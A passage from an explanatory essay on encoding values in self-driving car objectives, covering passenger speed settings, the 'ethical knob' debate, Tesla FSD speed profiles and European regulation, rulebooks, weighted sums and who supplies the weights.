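| Fast | 4.5 m/s | 3.0 seconds | 0 |
| Comfort | 4.4 m/s | 6.4 seconds | 0 |

The fast policy finished only about 10 seconds sooner on a trip of about six minutes, presumably because lights and traffic delayed both policies. It also followed the vehicle ahead at less than half the distance, so a passenger's command about their own journey reduced someone else's safety margin. Twenty-five runs without a collision are encouraging but compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11% per trip.

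A separate reward for the stop command gives the car 2 points for each second at a standstill, nothing while it is braking, and −50 for holding speed or accelerating. The car stopped every time the researchers told it to. However, this reward has no term for collisions, the vehicle behind or where the car stops, and on a single lane the car could not pull over. If a passenger feels ill in a tunnel, the car needs to take these things into account.

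A language model converts what the passenger says into one of the three commands and asks for confirmation before the car acts. It interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly and mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for more careful driving. Confirmation lets the passenger correct such a mistake, but it delays the car's response by a few seconds in an emergency. The car would be safer if it started slowing down on anything that might mean "stop" and asked afterwards.

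Two further language-model modules detect when the car's behaviour conflicts with the request and explain why, for instance that it is slowing for a traffic light although the passenger asked for speed. Braoui and colleagues judged these explanations themselves, without testing them on passengers, and found them of little use for minor adjustments. Such explanations could support autonomy, because a passenger who knows why the car didn't carry out a request can decide whether to make a different one. With only three commands, though, passengers can't express much of what they want, such as gentle driving near schools and brisk driving elsewhere.

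### A slider with a limit

A slider gives the occupant finer control. Let its position x run from 0 (all comfort) to 1 (all progress), with the reward

$$r = (1-x)\,r_{\text{comfort}} + x\,r_{\text{progress}}$$

The car has caught up with a cyclist and has four possible trajectories. A fixed constraint excludes any trajectory whose risk to other people exceeds 5 millionths. All the numbers are invented.

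| Trajectory | Comfort | Progress | Risk to others (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Pass slowly, leaving plenty of room | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Pass briskly, leaving plenty of room | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Squeeze past at once | 3 | 10 | 9 |

The car stays behind if x is below 0.4, passes slowly between 0.4 and 0.6, and passes briskly above 0.6. The constraint prevents it from ever squeezing past, which it would otherwise do at any setting above about 0.44, including the middle of the slider.

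The occupant can therefore choose between patience and progress but cannot save time by taking a risk above the limit. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the slider has no effect and the car has to take the least dangerous one. An occupant who moves the slider from 0.1 to 0.3 behind this cyclist will also see no change, and may conclude that the slider is broken.

Even with the constraint, moving the slider from one end to the other quadruples the risk to others, from 1 to 4. Designers can reduce this effect by subtracting the risk to others from the reward, with a weight that the occupant cannot change. If each millionth of risk subtracts 1 point, the car stays behind the cyclist up to x = 0.6 and passes slowly above that. Passing briskly is no longer strictly best at any setting, so the occupant loses some choice, but the cyclist's risk never has to exceed 2. The slider also affects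 drivers behind the car, who have to wait if the occupant prefers to follow the cyclist, and the reward does not count their delay.

### The dispute over ethical settings

Some philosophers and lawyers would let occupants choose how much risk the car may impose on others, at least when a crash is unavoidable. Jason Millar, who later worked on the workshop for engineers, made the case in 2015. As Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, report it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

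1. A machine that carries out a moral choice acts as a proxy for somebody's judgement.
2. The responsibility for such a choice should stay with the car's user or owner, and not pass to its designer.
3. Designers should therefore make a reasonable effort to leave the choice to the user.

Contissa and colleagues turn this into a control with altruistic, impartial and egoistic modes, and then a continuous version. If x is the weight on the passenger's life and 1 − x the weight on a third party's, the car swerves to protect the third party when

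$$x\,p_{\text{passenger}} < (1-x)\,p_{\text{other}}$$

where p_passenger is the chance that swerving kills the passenger and p_other the chance that staying on course kills the other person. With x at 0.6 and chances of 50% and 90%, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the second chance is 70%, the right side falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. With x at 0.95, the car would rather kill a pedestrian for certain than accept a 10% chance of killing its passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and leave each legal system to set a limit. A cap of 0.9 on x would be just enough to prevent it.

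Contissa and colleagues argue mainly on legal grounds. Under the necessity defence, the law may excuse a driver who sacrifices others to save their own life. The defence may not cover a company that makes the same choice in advance, because a programmer is in no danger. They think it could apply again if the occupant makes the choice. This is doubtful, since the defence makes allowance for people under immediate threat, while an occupant would set the knob calmly, perhaps months before any crash. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes the usual distinction between killing and letting die. When the occupant's life is not at stake, they would have the car ignore the knob and minimise deaths.

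Gogoll and Müller argue for a single mandatory setting, on the ground that personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Whatever others choose, each person is safer in a car that puts its own occupants first.
2. If people have a choice, most will therefore choose such a car.
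3. When everybody does, everybody faces more risk than if all cars minimised total harm.
4. A mandatory setting that minimises total harm is therefore in each person's own interest.

In the table below, the numbers are an occupant's yearly risk of death in millionths, and are invented.

| | Other cars impartial | Other cars selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Own car impartial | 10 | 16 |
| Own car selfish | 8 | 14 |

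Choosing a selfish car lowers the risk by 2 in either column, but if everyone does it, the risk rises from 10 to 14.

The first step is an empirical claim, and the simulations of fair planners give it only mixed support. If selfish cars are hardly any safer for their occupants on real roads, people have little reason to choose selfish settings but also lose little if a government forbids them. The second step has better support. In 2015 surveys that Contissa and colleagues cite, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also opposed making the impartial setting compulsory, so a mandate could put some buyers off.

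The conclusion also doesn't follow if something else changes the incentives. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings, which might make the impartial setting a better deal. But rich occupants could still pay to shift risk onto strangers.

A better reason for common rules is that pedestrians and cyclists, whom the table leaves out, have no setting to choose but are exposed to occupants' choices. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that many individual preferences could add up to a systematic disadvantage for older people or cyclists. They would give the final decision to a parliament or government that represents everyone affected. This argument holds even if most occupants would choose generously.

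*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and argues for having none. This might spare occupants from making moral choices, but the software would still contain them, since omitting a person's risk from the cost function gives it a weight of zero. Legislators have been slow to regulate these choices. Germany led the world with a law on self-driving cars in 2021, but Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the law's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

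These objections don't defeat Millar's claim as it applies to choices that mainly concern the occupant, such as the route, ride comfort or the pace within a safe limit. Society can fix the limit on risk to others and let the occupant set the slider.

### Driving styles on sale

The best-known commercial settings are those of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, stresses that this is a driver-assistance system and that the driver remains responsible. Visconti's *Tesla FSD update makes speed profiles available on more roads* describes the three profiles it had in 2024. Chill kept to slower lanes, Hurry drove faster and changed lanes more often, and Standard was in between. Drivers could separately set the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*.

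EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that Tesla brought back a profile called Mad Max on 16 October 2025. It drives faster than the Hurry profile and changes lanes more often. Within a day, according to Electrek, people had seen it roll through stop signs and exceed the speed limit by more than 15 mph. Tesla had recalled an earlier version of the software in 2022 because it made rolling stops.

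NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its "Mad Max" profile. The agency had already opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas that month, after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes NHTSA as saying that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

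In version 14 of its FSD software, Tesla replaced American drivers' own maximum speed setting with five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max. In Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a columnist who tried the Hurry profile found that it drove at 75 mph in a 65 mph zone. He could change profile or switch the system off, but could not set it to 65 mph. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), adds that the profiles' speeds can change between software updates and that owners often take over because the speed is wrong. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* reports that drivers have received speeding tickets while using the system.

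Respect for autonomy would favor the reverse of this arrangement. A driver has a good claim to stay at the speed limit, especially since the driver would get any ticket, but a weaker claim to speed, because speeding puts other people at risk. The profiles also tie speed to lane changes, so a driver cannot combine a brisk style with a lawful speed.

European regulators have concentrated on how far above the speed limit drivers can set the system. The system that RDW approved in April 2026 let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the limit, intended for safety and traffic flow. In a 30 km/h zone this allowed 45 km/h, which increases the braking distance at 6 m/s² from 5.8 to 13 metres. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council told RDW that the system seemed to go beyond even forthcoming international rules. Traficom, the Finnish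 transport agency, noted that speed control that adapts to other traffic deviates from current legislation. In June, Sweden asked for any margin above the limit to be removed, according to Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită*.

In September, a Belgian road-safety group found that the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*). Germany then made its support for EU-wide approval conditional on a margin over the limit of at most 10%. On 3 November, RDW approved that cap and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) notes that the margin now also resets to zero each time the car starts, so the driver has to choose to speed on every trip instead of once. At 33 km/h, the most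 the cap allows in a 30 km/h zone, the stopping distance is 7 metres.

Ten countries accept the approval so far. In *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*, Lautier expects a vote on extending it to the rest of the Union in December at the earliest. Sweden still wants no margin above the speed limit, and France objects to speeding in towns. Sweden treats the limit as a constraint on the occupant's choice, which the compromise lets the occupant loosen slightly. Sweden has the better argument, because traffic law already settles how much speed the public will tolerate. A driver might need the margin to avoid immediate danger, but an override would cover that case.

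### Occupants who change their minds

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, calls a maximum-speed control an "anti-pattern", a programmer's term for a common but poor solution. Tesla's alternative, according to 凤凰网, is to train the software to fit occupants' preferences. A learned style saves occupants from adjusting settings, but it is based on their past behavior, which may not reflect what they want now.

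Suppose the car keeps an estimate of the slider position its owner would choose, and after each trip moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the position that best explains the owner's behaviour on that trip. For years the owner has driven at 0.9. Then a friend is injured while cycling, and from that day the owner drives at 0.2. After n trips the estimate is

$$\hat{x}_n = 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9^{\,n}$$

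The estimate falls below 0.6 after 6 trips and below 0.4 after 12. Until then, the car in the slider example keeps overtaking cyclists for an owner who has decided to stay behind them. If the estimate moves half the way each time, 2 trips are enough to bring it below 0.4. But one hurried drive to a hospital then raises it from 0.2 to 0.55, and the car overtakes the next cyclist.

Changing the learning rate does not solve this, because behaviour alone does not show whether the owner has changed their mind or is having an unusual day. The owner knows and can say so. An explicit choice should therefore override the estimate immediately and remain in effect until the owner withdraws it.

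The problem also affects people whose behaviour is stable. Someone who drives too fast when late, and regrets it, may want a car that does not copy the habit. A program that learns from their driving will learn the habit but not the regret, because only the habit appears in the data. Learning from takeovers has a similar flaw, because an owner who has given up correcting the car produces the same data as one who is content. The car could instead show the owner what it has inferred ("You usually overtake cyclists as soon as you can. Should I?") and wait for an answer before adopting it. The owner can then reject a preference even when the data supports it.

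## Combining several values in one objective

A car's designers may write separate terms for lawfulness, fairness, courtesy, honest signals and the wishes of its occupants. These terms will often favour different trajectories, but the car can follow only one, so the software needs some way to combine them into a single choice.

### Weights as exchange rates

The usual method is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

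Each r is the reward for one value and each w is its weight. The ratio between two weights is the exchange rate between the two values. In the stalled-vehicle example, one second over the centre line counted as much as 50 seconds of waiting.

The exchange rate between two values depends on their units, which is why entering speed in km/h slowed the car so much in the crosswalk formula. A company that claims to weight lawfulness and punctuality equally therefore tells the public very little unless it also gives the units.

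### A compromise that no weights can select

Suppose engineers are choosing among three policies and score each from 0 to 10 on lawfulness and punctuality. The strict policy scores 10 on lawfulness and 0 on punctuality, the hurried policy scores 0 and 10, and the balanced policy scores 4 on both. The weights on the two values add up to 1.

| Policy | Total if lawfulness has a weight of 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
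|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (10, 0) | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Hurried (0, 10) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Balanced (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the weight on lawfulness is w, the strict policy scores 10w and the hurried one 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, so the balanced policy never wins. An engineer who tries different weights will see the car switch between the hurried and strict policies at 0.5, and may conclude that no compromise exists. A balanced policy that scored 6 and 6 would win at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum misses only compromises that fall below a straight line between the scores of the strict and hurried policies.

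The weighted sum's rejection of the balanced policy is reasonable if only the fleet's average matters. A car that tossed a coin before each drive to choose between the strict and hurried policies would average 5 on both values. But half the drives would then score 0 for lawfulness, and the fleet's average does not help the people those cars pass. Engineers who want every drive to be acceptable can select the balanced policy by adding a constraint that lawfulness be at least 3 and then maximising punctuality. They could also maximise the lower of the two scores, which is 4 for the balanced policy and 0 for the others.

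### Rulebooks

A priority order ranks values instead of setting how much of one can be traded for another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that nuTonomy used in its self-driving cars. A rule is a formula for how badly a trajectory violates a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

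The rules measure degrees of violation because a car sometimes cannot avoid breaking one. If a speeding rule scored any violation as 1 and compliance as 0, a car that had to exceed the limit for a moment would not improve its score by slowing down afterward. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring speeding as the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

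A rulebook can leave some rules unranked. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

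The rulebook ranks getting past highest and length lowest. If it ranks keeping to the lane above clearance, the car squeezes past on b, and if it ranks clearance higher, the car crosses the line on c. If it ranks neither above the other, it rules out a and d but leaves the choice between b and c open.

A rulebook can leave some rules unranked, so a regulator can fix the rankings it cares about and leave the others to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference in the original rulebook. Their cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups. They considered it settled only that human safety comes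 first, and wanted public debate and regulation to decide the other rankings that concern safety and liability.

In one experiment, researchers gave an automated car's planner input showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards the car, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with its braking limited to 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road.

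This ranking protects a driver who has done nothing wrong, as the duty of care does. However, it would also make the car accept a deadly crash with a wrong-way driver to avoid scratching a blameless driver's bumper. A higher-ranked rule about harm to people would prevent that. But fault would then hardly ever affect the choice, because two crashes almost never do exactly the same amount of harm.

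### Ties and tolerances

The same problem affects every strict priority order. Suppose one trajectory has a collision risk of 1.00 in a million and no delay, and another has a risk of 0.99 in a million and a ten-minute delay. If risk ranks first, the car chooses the second. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, warn that a car that puts clearance strictly before progress may stand still for a negligible gain in clearance. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in punctuality can outweigh any violation. A strict ranking prevents this, but it also prevents the car from accepting even the smallest violation for any gain in punctuality.

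One remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can produce circular preferences. In the example below, risk ranks above delay, and differences in risk of 0.5 or less count as ties.

| Trajectory | Risk (millionths) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 60 |
| B | 1.4 | 30 |
| C | 1.8 | 0 |

Trajectory B beats trajectory A because their risks tie and B is faster. Trajectory C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A's risk is 0.8 lower, which is too large a difference to count as a tie. Each trajectory loses to another, so none is best.

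Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoids the circle by counting only the risk above a fixed threshold:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max(\rho(\tau) - \gamma,\ 0)$$

Here ρ is the risk that trajectory τ violates the rule, and γ is the threshold. If γ is 1.5, A and B both score 0 and C scores 0.3, so the car chooses B. Wongpiromsarn proves that such a rulebook never produces circular preferences. Differences in risk below the threshold no longer count, but a small difference can still decide the choice if either risk exceeds it. For example, a trajectory with a risk of 1.51 loses to one with a risk of 1.49, regardless of delay.

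Designers also have to choose how to measure risk. Suppose one trajectory has a 10% chance of breaking a rule by 10 units and otherwise keeps it, while another always breaks it by 2 units. The first has a lower average violation (1 unit versus 2), but in the worst 10% of cases it averages 10 units, while the second still averages 2. Wongpiromsarn lets designers pick a different measure for each rule, so they could judge collisions by the worst cases and comfort by the average.

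Thresholds now appear in planners meant to run while the car drives. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) combines model predictive control with 25 rules, including limits of 5 m/s³ on jerk and 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration. A single multiplier of 1.25 tightens several thresholds. The number of rules is a poor guide to what such a rulebook protects, since two of the 25 measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive, and the rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no trajectory can violate.

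### Learning with a priority order

Abouelazm and colleagues built a priority order into reinforcement learning. Their program estimates the return of each action separately for five objectives. In order of rank, these are safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), risk (keeping clear of others), lane keeping, progress and comfort. It then chooses an action by elimination:

1. It compares every pair of actions on safety and removes any action that another beats by more than a set tolerance.
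2. It compares the remaining actions on risk, then on lane keeping and so on down the list, removing the losers each time.
3. It picks at random from the actions that are left.

Elimination always leaves at least one action, even when preferences are circular. In the example of A, B and C, it would remove C for its risk and then choose B over A. But if A were unavailable, C would tie with B on risk and be chosen for its shorter delay. An option that the car never takes can therefore change its choice.

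The order also affects training. A learning program usually estimates the return of an action by assuming it will choose the best action at the next step. Abouelazm and colleagues restrict that choice to actions that have not been eliminated, so the estimate for comfort, for example, can't be based on a later manoeuvre that is smooth but dangerous.

The method for scoring actions also seems to do less than the paper claims. For each action, the program estimates a distribution of possible returns. It then scores the action by its distance from an ideal distribution, which takes the best value that any action reaches at each point. Because no action exceeds the ideal, the ideal cancels out when the program subtracts one score from another. As printed, the comparison therefore reduces to the difference between average returns. An action that always returns 0 ties with one that returns −3, 0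 or 3 with equal probability, though most people would want to distinguish the two for safety.

They tested the program in CARLA, a driving simulator, at three intersections without signals that it had not been trained on. The table gives the share of drives that succeeded and, in brackets, the share that ended in a collision. Density is the number of other road users as a fraction of the maximum.

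| Traffic density | Weighted sum | Five estimates, averaged | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% (25%) | 59% (40%) | 82% (18%) |
| 0.75 | 51% (47%) | 37% (62%) | 68% (31%) |
| 1.0 | 43% (54%) | 39% (60%) | 64% (35%) |

Keeping the five estimates separate did not help when the program then averaged them, so the improvement seems to come from the ranking. The improvement also depended on the tolerance, which was 0.2 for the results in the table. At 0.4, the ranked program collided in 51% of drives in the densest traffic, hardly fewer than the weighted sum. The paper reports no results for a tolerance of zero, so the tests can't show how badly strict priority would have done.

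A variant that used the ranking when driving but ignored it in training collided slightly less often at every traffic density. It left the road more often, but had slightly fewer collisions and road departures combined. Abouelazm and colleagues preferred the other version because it completed more drives in heavier traffic. By their own ranking, which puts safety first, the variant was at least as good, although the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. A program that ranks safety first must still predict which actions are safe, and even the preferred version collided in over a third of drives in the densest traffic.

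### Weights that change with the scene

Fixed weights and fixed ranks both assume that the same trade-off suits every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving with several objectives, provides some evidence against this. It compares rulebooks with people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Safety always ranked first, but a separate ranking for each type of scene matched people's choices better than a single ranking for all scenes. No ranking could have matched everyone, because the median participant agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time.

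Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, adjust the weights continuously. Their program learns to control a car's speed near a crosswalk that a parked vehicle hides. The reward has terms for safety, efficiency and smoothness, adapted from the 2018 crosswalk study by Thornton and colleagues. The safety term is

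$$g_{\text{safety}} = -\left(\zeta\,\frac{v^2}{d + \epsilon} + \eta\,\mathbf{1}(d = 0)\right)$$

where v is the car's speed, d is its distance from the pedestrian, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second part subtracts a penalty η if the car hits the pedestrian, and ζ weights the first part.

The fraction v²/d is twice the deceleration the car would need to stop just short of the pedestrian. At 10 m/s and 40 metres away, the car needs to brake at 1.25 m/s², and the fraction is 2.5. If the car brakes steadily at that rate, the fraction stays at 2.5 until the car stops. If it holds its speed, the fraction reaches 10 at a distance of 10 metres.

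The weights on safety and efficiency come from six rules about the scene. Three raise the weight on safety: a pedestrian is on the road ahead, a pedestrian is on a crosswalk, or another vehicle hides a crosswalk. The other three raise the weight on efficiency: the lane is empty and has no crosswalk, the car is approaching a clear crosswalk, or it has reached one. Image-recognition software supplies a confidence between 0 and 1 for each rule, and the weight on safety is

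$$w_{\text{safety}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(\beta_1 c_1 + \beta_2 c_2 + \beta_3 c_3)$$

where each c is a confidence and each β sets the importance of a rule. If every β is 1 and the software is 90% confident that a van hides the crosswalk, but sees no pedestrian, the weight is 0.3. If a pedestrian then steps out and the three confidences become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, it rises to 0.7.

Asodia and colleagues tested the program in CARLA at three levels of pedestrian traffic, with the pedestrian either partly or fully hidden, and ran each of the six combinations 100 times. They also trained versions with some rules removed.

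| Rules in the reward | Collisions across the six settings |
|---|---|
| All six | 1–5% |
| All efficiency rules, but only the first safety rule | 89–98% |
| All safety rules, but only the first efficiency rule | 2–8% |
| Only the first rule of each kind | 6–21% |

Their earlier reward, which adjusted the weights by risk factors, led to collisions in 2–11% of runs. Removing two safety rules made the results far worse, but removing two efficiency rules as well reversed most of the decline. The balance between the two weights therefore seems to matter more than any single rule. With too few efficiency rules, the car drove too cautiously and ran out of time in 19% of runs in light traffic with a partly hidden pedestrian.

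The weight on safety also multiplies the collision penalty. If the image software fails to detect a pedestrian and no other safety rule applies, the weight is zero, and the program loses no reward for hitting that person in training. Keeping the collision penalty outside the weighted term would avoid this.

The weights were unstable near the crosswalk too. In one run, they swung as people stepped on and off the crosswalk, and the car made a brief false start while it was still occupied. Similar swings in training may have contributed to the false start, but the swings in this run cannot have caused it directly, because the trained car does not calculate its reward as it drives.

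Changing the exchange rate between scenes can also be wasteful. Suppose a car accepts a 4-second delay on one street to reduce risk by one in a million, but refuses a 2-second delay on another street for the same benefit. If it refused the first delay and accepted the second, its passengers would save 2 seconds at the same total risk. A designer therefore needs a reason for using different rates, such as the presence of children. Greater danger alone doesn't justify a higher weight on risk, because a good risk term already rises with the danger and the higher weight would count it twice.

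### Scoring a trajectory by several people's reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, attach the weights to people instead of values. Their test case is the car behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The cyclist is riding at 5 km/h and no other traffic is coming. The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants room and does not want a car close behind for long. Each trajectory T gets the score

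$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_i w_i\,S_i(T)$$

where S_i is how well the trajectory fits person i's reasons, from 0 to 1, and w_i is that person's weight. B is a balance function, which is 1 when everyone has equal weight and 0 when anyone has none.

The car could overtake the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight on the cyclist favoured the large gap, and more weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind.

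The formulas for each person's reasons influence this result as much as the weights do. The policymaker's score falls gradually, to 0.82 when the car is one metre over the line and 0.50 when it is 3.5 metres over, a full lane's width. The driver's score falls to 0.37 within 5 seconds after the driver's patience runs out. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing. If any crossing scored 0, staying behind would look much better.

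They also found that small changes in the weights could abruptly switch the chosen trajectory. An example with invented scores shows how this happens:

| Trajectory | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Overtake | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the driver and cyclist equally share the weight the policymaker does not have, the car overtakes when the policymaker's weight is 0.55 and stays behind when it is 0.56. The totals for the two actions are almost equal at that point, so the choice makes little difference to the designer's objective, but it matters a great deal to the cyclist and under the law. Designers could at least record how close the totals were, so that an investigator can distinguish a clear decision from a near tie.

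The balance function is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, the formula gives a balance of about 0.40 (the paper gives 0.487). But the balance depends only on the weights, so once they are set, it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number. It cannot change which trajectory scores highest, except by reducing every score to zero. It can discourage lopsided weights only if designers use it when choosing them. A minimum score for each person would protect the cyclist more directly, because it could rule out a trajectory.

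### Settling conflicts during design

Designers can also look for conflicts before the car has to resolve them. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, define a conflict as a situation in which, given what the car believes, no course of action clearly serves its goals better than the others. They propose a procedure with five steps:

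1. Make cautious assumptions about what each stakeholder values.
2. Model typical encounters, including each party's goals, beliefs and possible actions.
3. Search the model for situations in which goals conflict.
4. Show these situations to stakeholders and discuss them.
5. Revise the model and repeat the search.

Suppose the model shows that a car can pass cyclists at a legal distance that still frightens them. Designers can change the car's beliefs by adding sensors that detect signs of discomfort, its behaviour by disabling close overtaking, or its goals by relaxing the target for travel time. Any of these changes may remove the conflict. Designers who talk to cyclists might also learn that splashing and noise bother them as much as close passing does, which adjusting the existing weights would not reveal.

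Some conflicts will remain, so Rakow and colleagues would specify where the car may resolve them itself. In their highway example, it may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow as long as the trip takes no more than 20% longer. If the car becomes 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do.

The proposal is conceptual, and Rakow and colleagues have not tested it on a vehicle. They treat the three goals in the example as incomparable and let the car choose by "situational judgement", which somebody would still have to program. One of their suggestions is a quota, such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance driven. A car could meet this quota on stretches where doing so doesn't reduce efficiency and ignore the environment everywhere else. The car can ask the driver on a highway, where there is time for an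 answer, but at a hidden crosswalk the designers have to settle the conflict in advance.

### Is there a correct weight?

Some people would object to all these methods on the ground that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for comparing them. This is a stronger claim than saying that they are hard to measure. The argument runs as follows:

1. A weight states how much of one value makes up for a given loss of another.
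2. For some pairs of values, such as a passenger's privacy and a pedestrian's safety, there is no such amount.
3. No weight between those values is therefore correct.

A small improvement can help test the second step. Suppose a family cannot decide between a car with an interior camera, which makes the ride safer for a child, and one without, which respects the child's privacy. If the two cars were equally good, a slightly better camera would make the first car the better choice. If the family is still undecided even then, the two cars were not equal, and neither was better. A weighted sum cannot represent such a case, because any improvement breaks a tie between two totals.

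A rulebook can leave some rules unranked. Wongpiromsarn suggests that the safety of property and the safety of animals may be incomparable, for example. But a car that has to hit either a fence or a dog will still hit one of them, so leaving the rules unranked only postpones the choice. Censi and colleagues expect developers to resolve such gaps until the planner has a complete order.

A common argument is that every choice reveals a trade-off. If a car crosses the lane line to give a cyclist an extra metre but not an extra ten centimetres, its behaviour implies an exchange rate between staying in lane and giving the cyclist room, whether or not its designers believe one exists. Economists call this revealed preference. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) applies the idea to driving and traces it to Afriat's work on when a utility function (a formula that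 scores outcomes) can explain a set of observed choices.

Designers make trade-offs even when they don't state them, but not every choice reveals a weight. If a car picks the balanced policy (4, 4) over (10, 0) and (0, 10), no pair of weights can explain the choice. If it ranks B above A, C above B and A above C, no utility function can describe its rankings. Even a consistent choice usually fits many different weights.

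A revealed exchange rate may also be a bad one. If a car chose between hitting the fence and hitting the dog by tossing a coin, an observer could calculate a rate from the result, but nobody would think it was justified. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) suggests offering designers, owners and policymakers a set of ready-made utility functions, which would make moral trade-offs computable even though universal agreement on a vehicle's morality is unlikely. This is a practical way to program a car, but it does not answer the objection, because the weights in a computable function can still be wrong.

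Even if values are incommensurable, some weights are plainly wrong, such as zero for a pedestrian's safety. Designers can therefore work with a range of defensible weights instead of searching for a single correct one. In the example with the cyclist, if people would accept any weight on the policymaker from 0.3 to 0.5, the car overtakes at every weight in that range, so it doesn't matter that none is uniquely correct. If the range is 0.5 to 0.6, the weights don't determine whether the car should overtake, and someone with the authority to decide must choose and give reasons.

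## Whose values, and how they are measured

Designers can take the numbers for a reward function from several sources. Each records something different and leaves some people out.

| Source | What it records | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | The judgement of the people who write the software | Almost everyone else, especially people outside the car |
| Experts | The reasons of people who know the technology, the law or ethics | Road users without that expertise |
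| Public surveys | What people say they would choose in situations described to them | Anyone the survey does not reach, and usually children |
| Ratings of behaviour | Which of two manoeuvres people think is better | Everyone except the raters, who may be very few |
| Observed driving | What drivers do, including habits they regret | People who do not drive |
| Law-making | What a legislature has decided | Children, foreign visitors and others without a vote |

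Designers also influence the results from the other sources, because they write the survey questions, choose the experts and decide how much the answers count. Stakeholder analysis can identify whom to ask, but it does not produce weights.

### Asking experts

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 of the 35 experts on automated vehicles they had invited. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, in fields from motion planning to law. Asked open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, the experts gave thirteen kinds of reason, including legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. They then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The road had a double yellow line, the oncoming lane was empty, and the passenger had to get to an important meeting.

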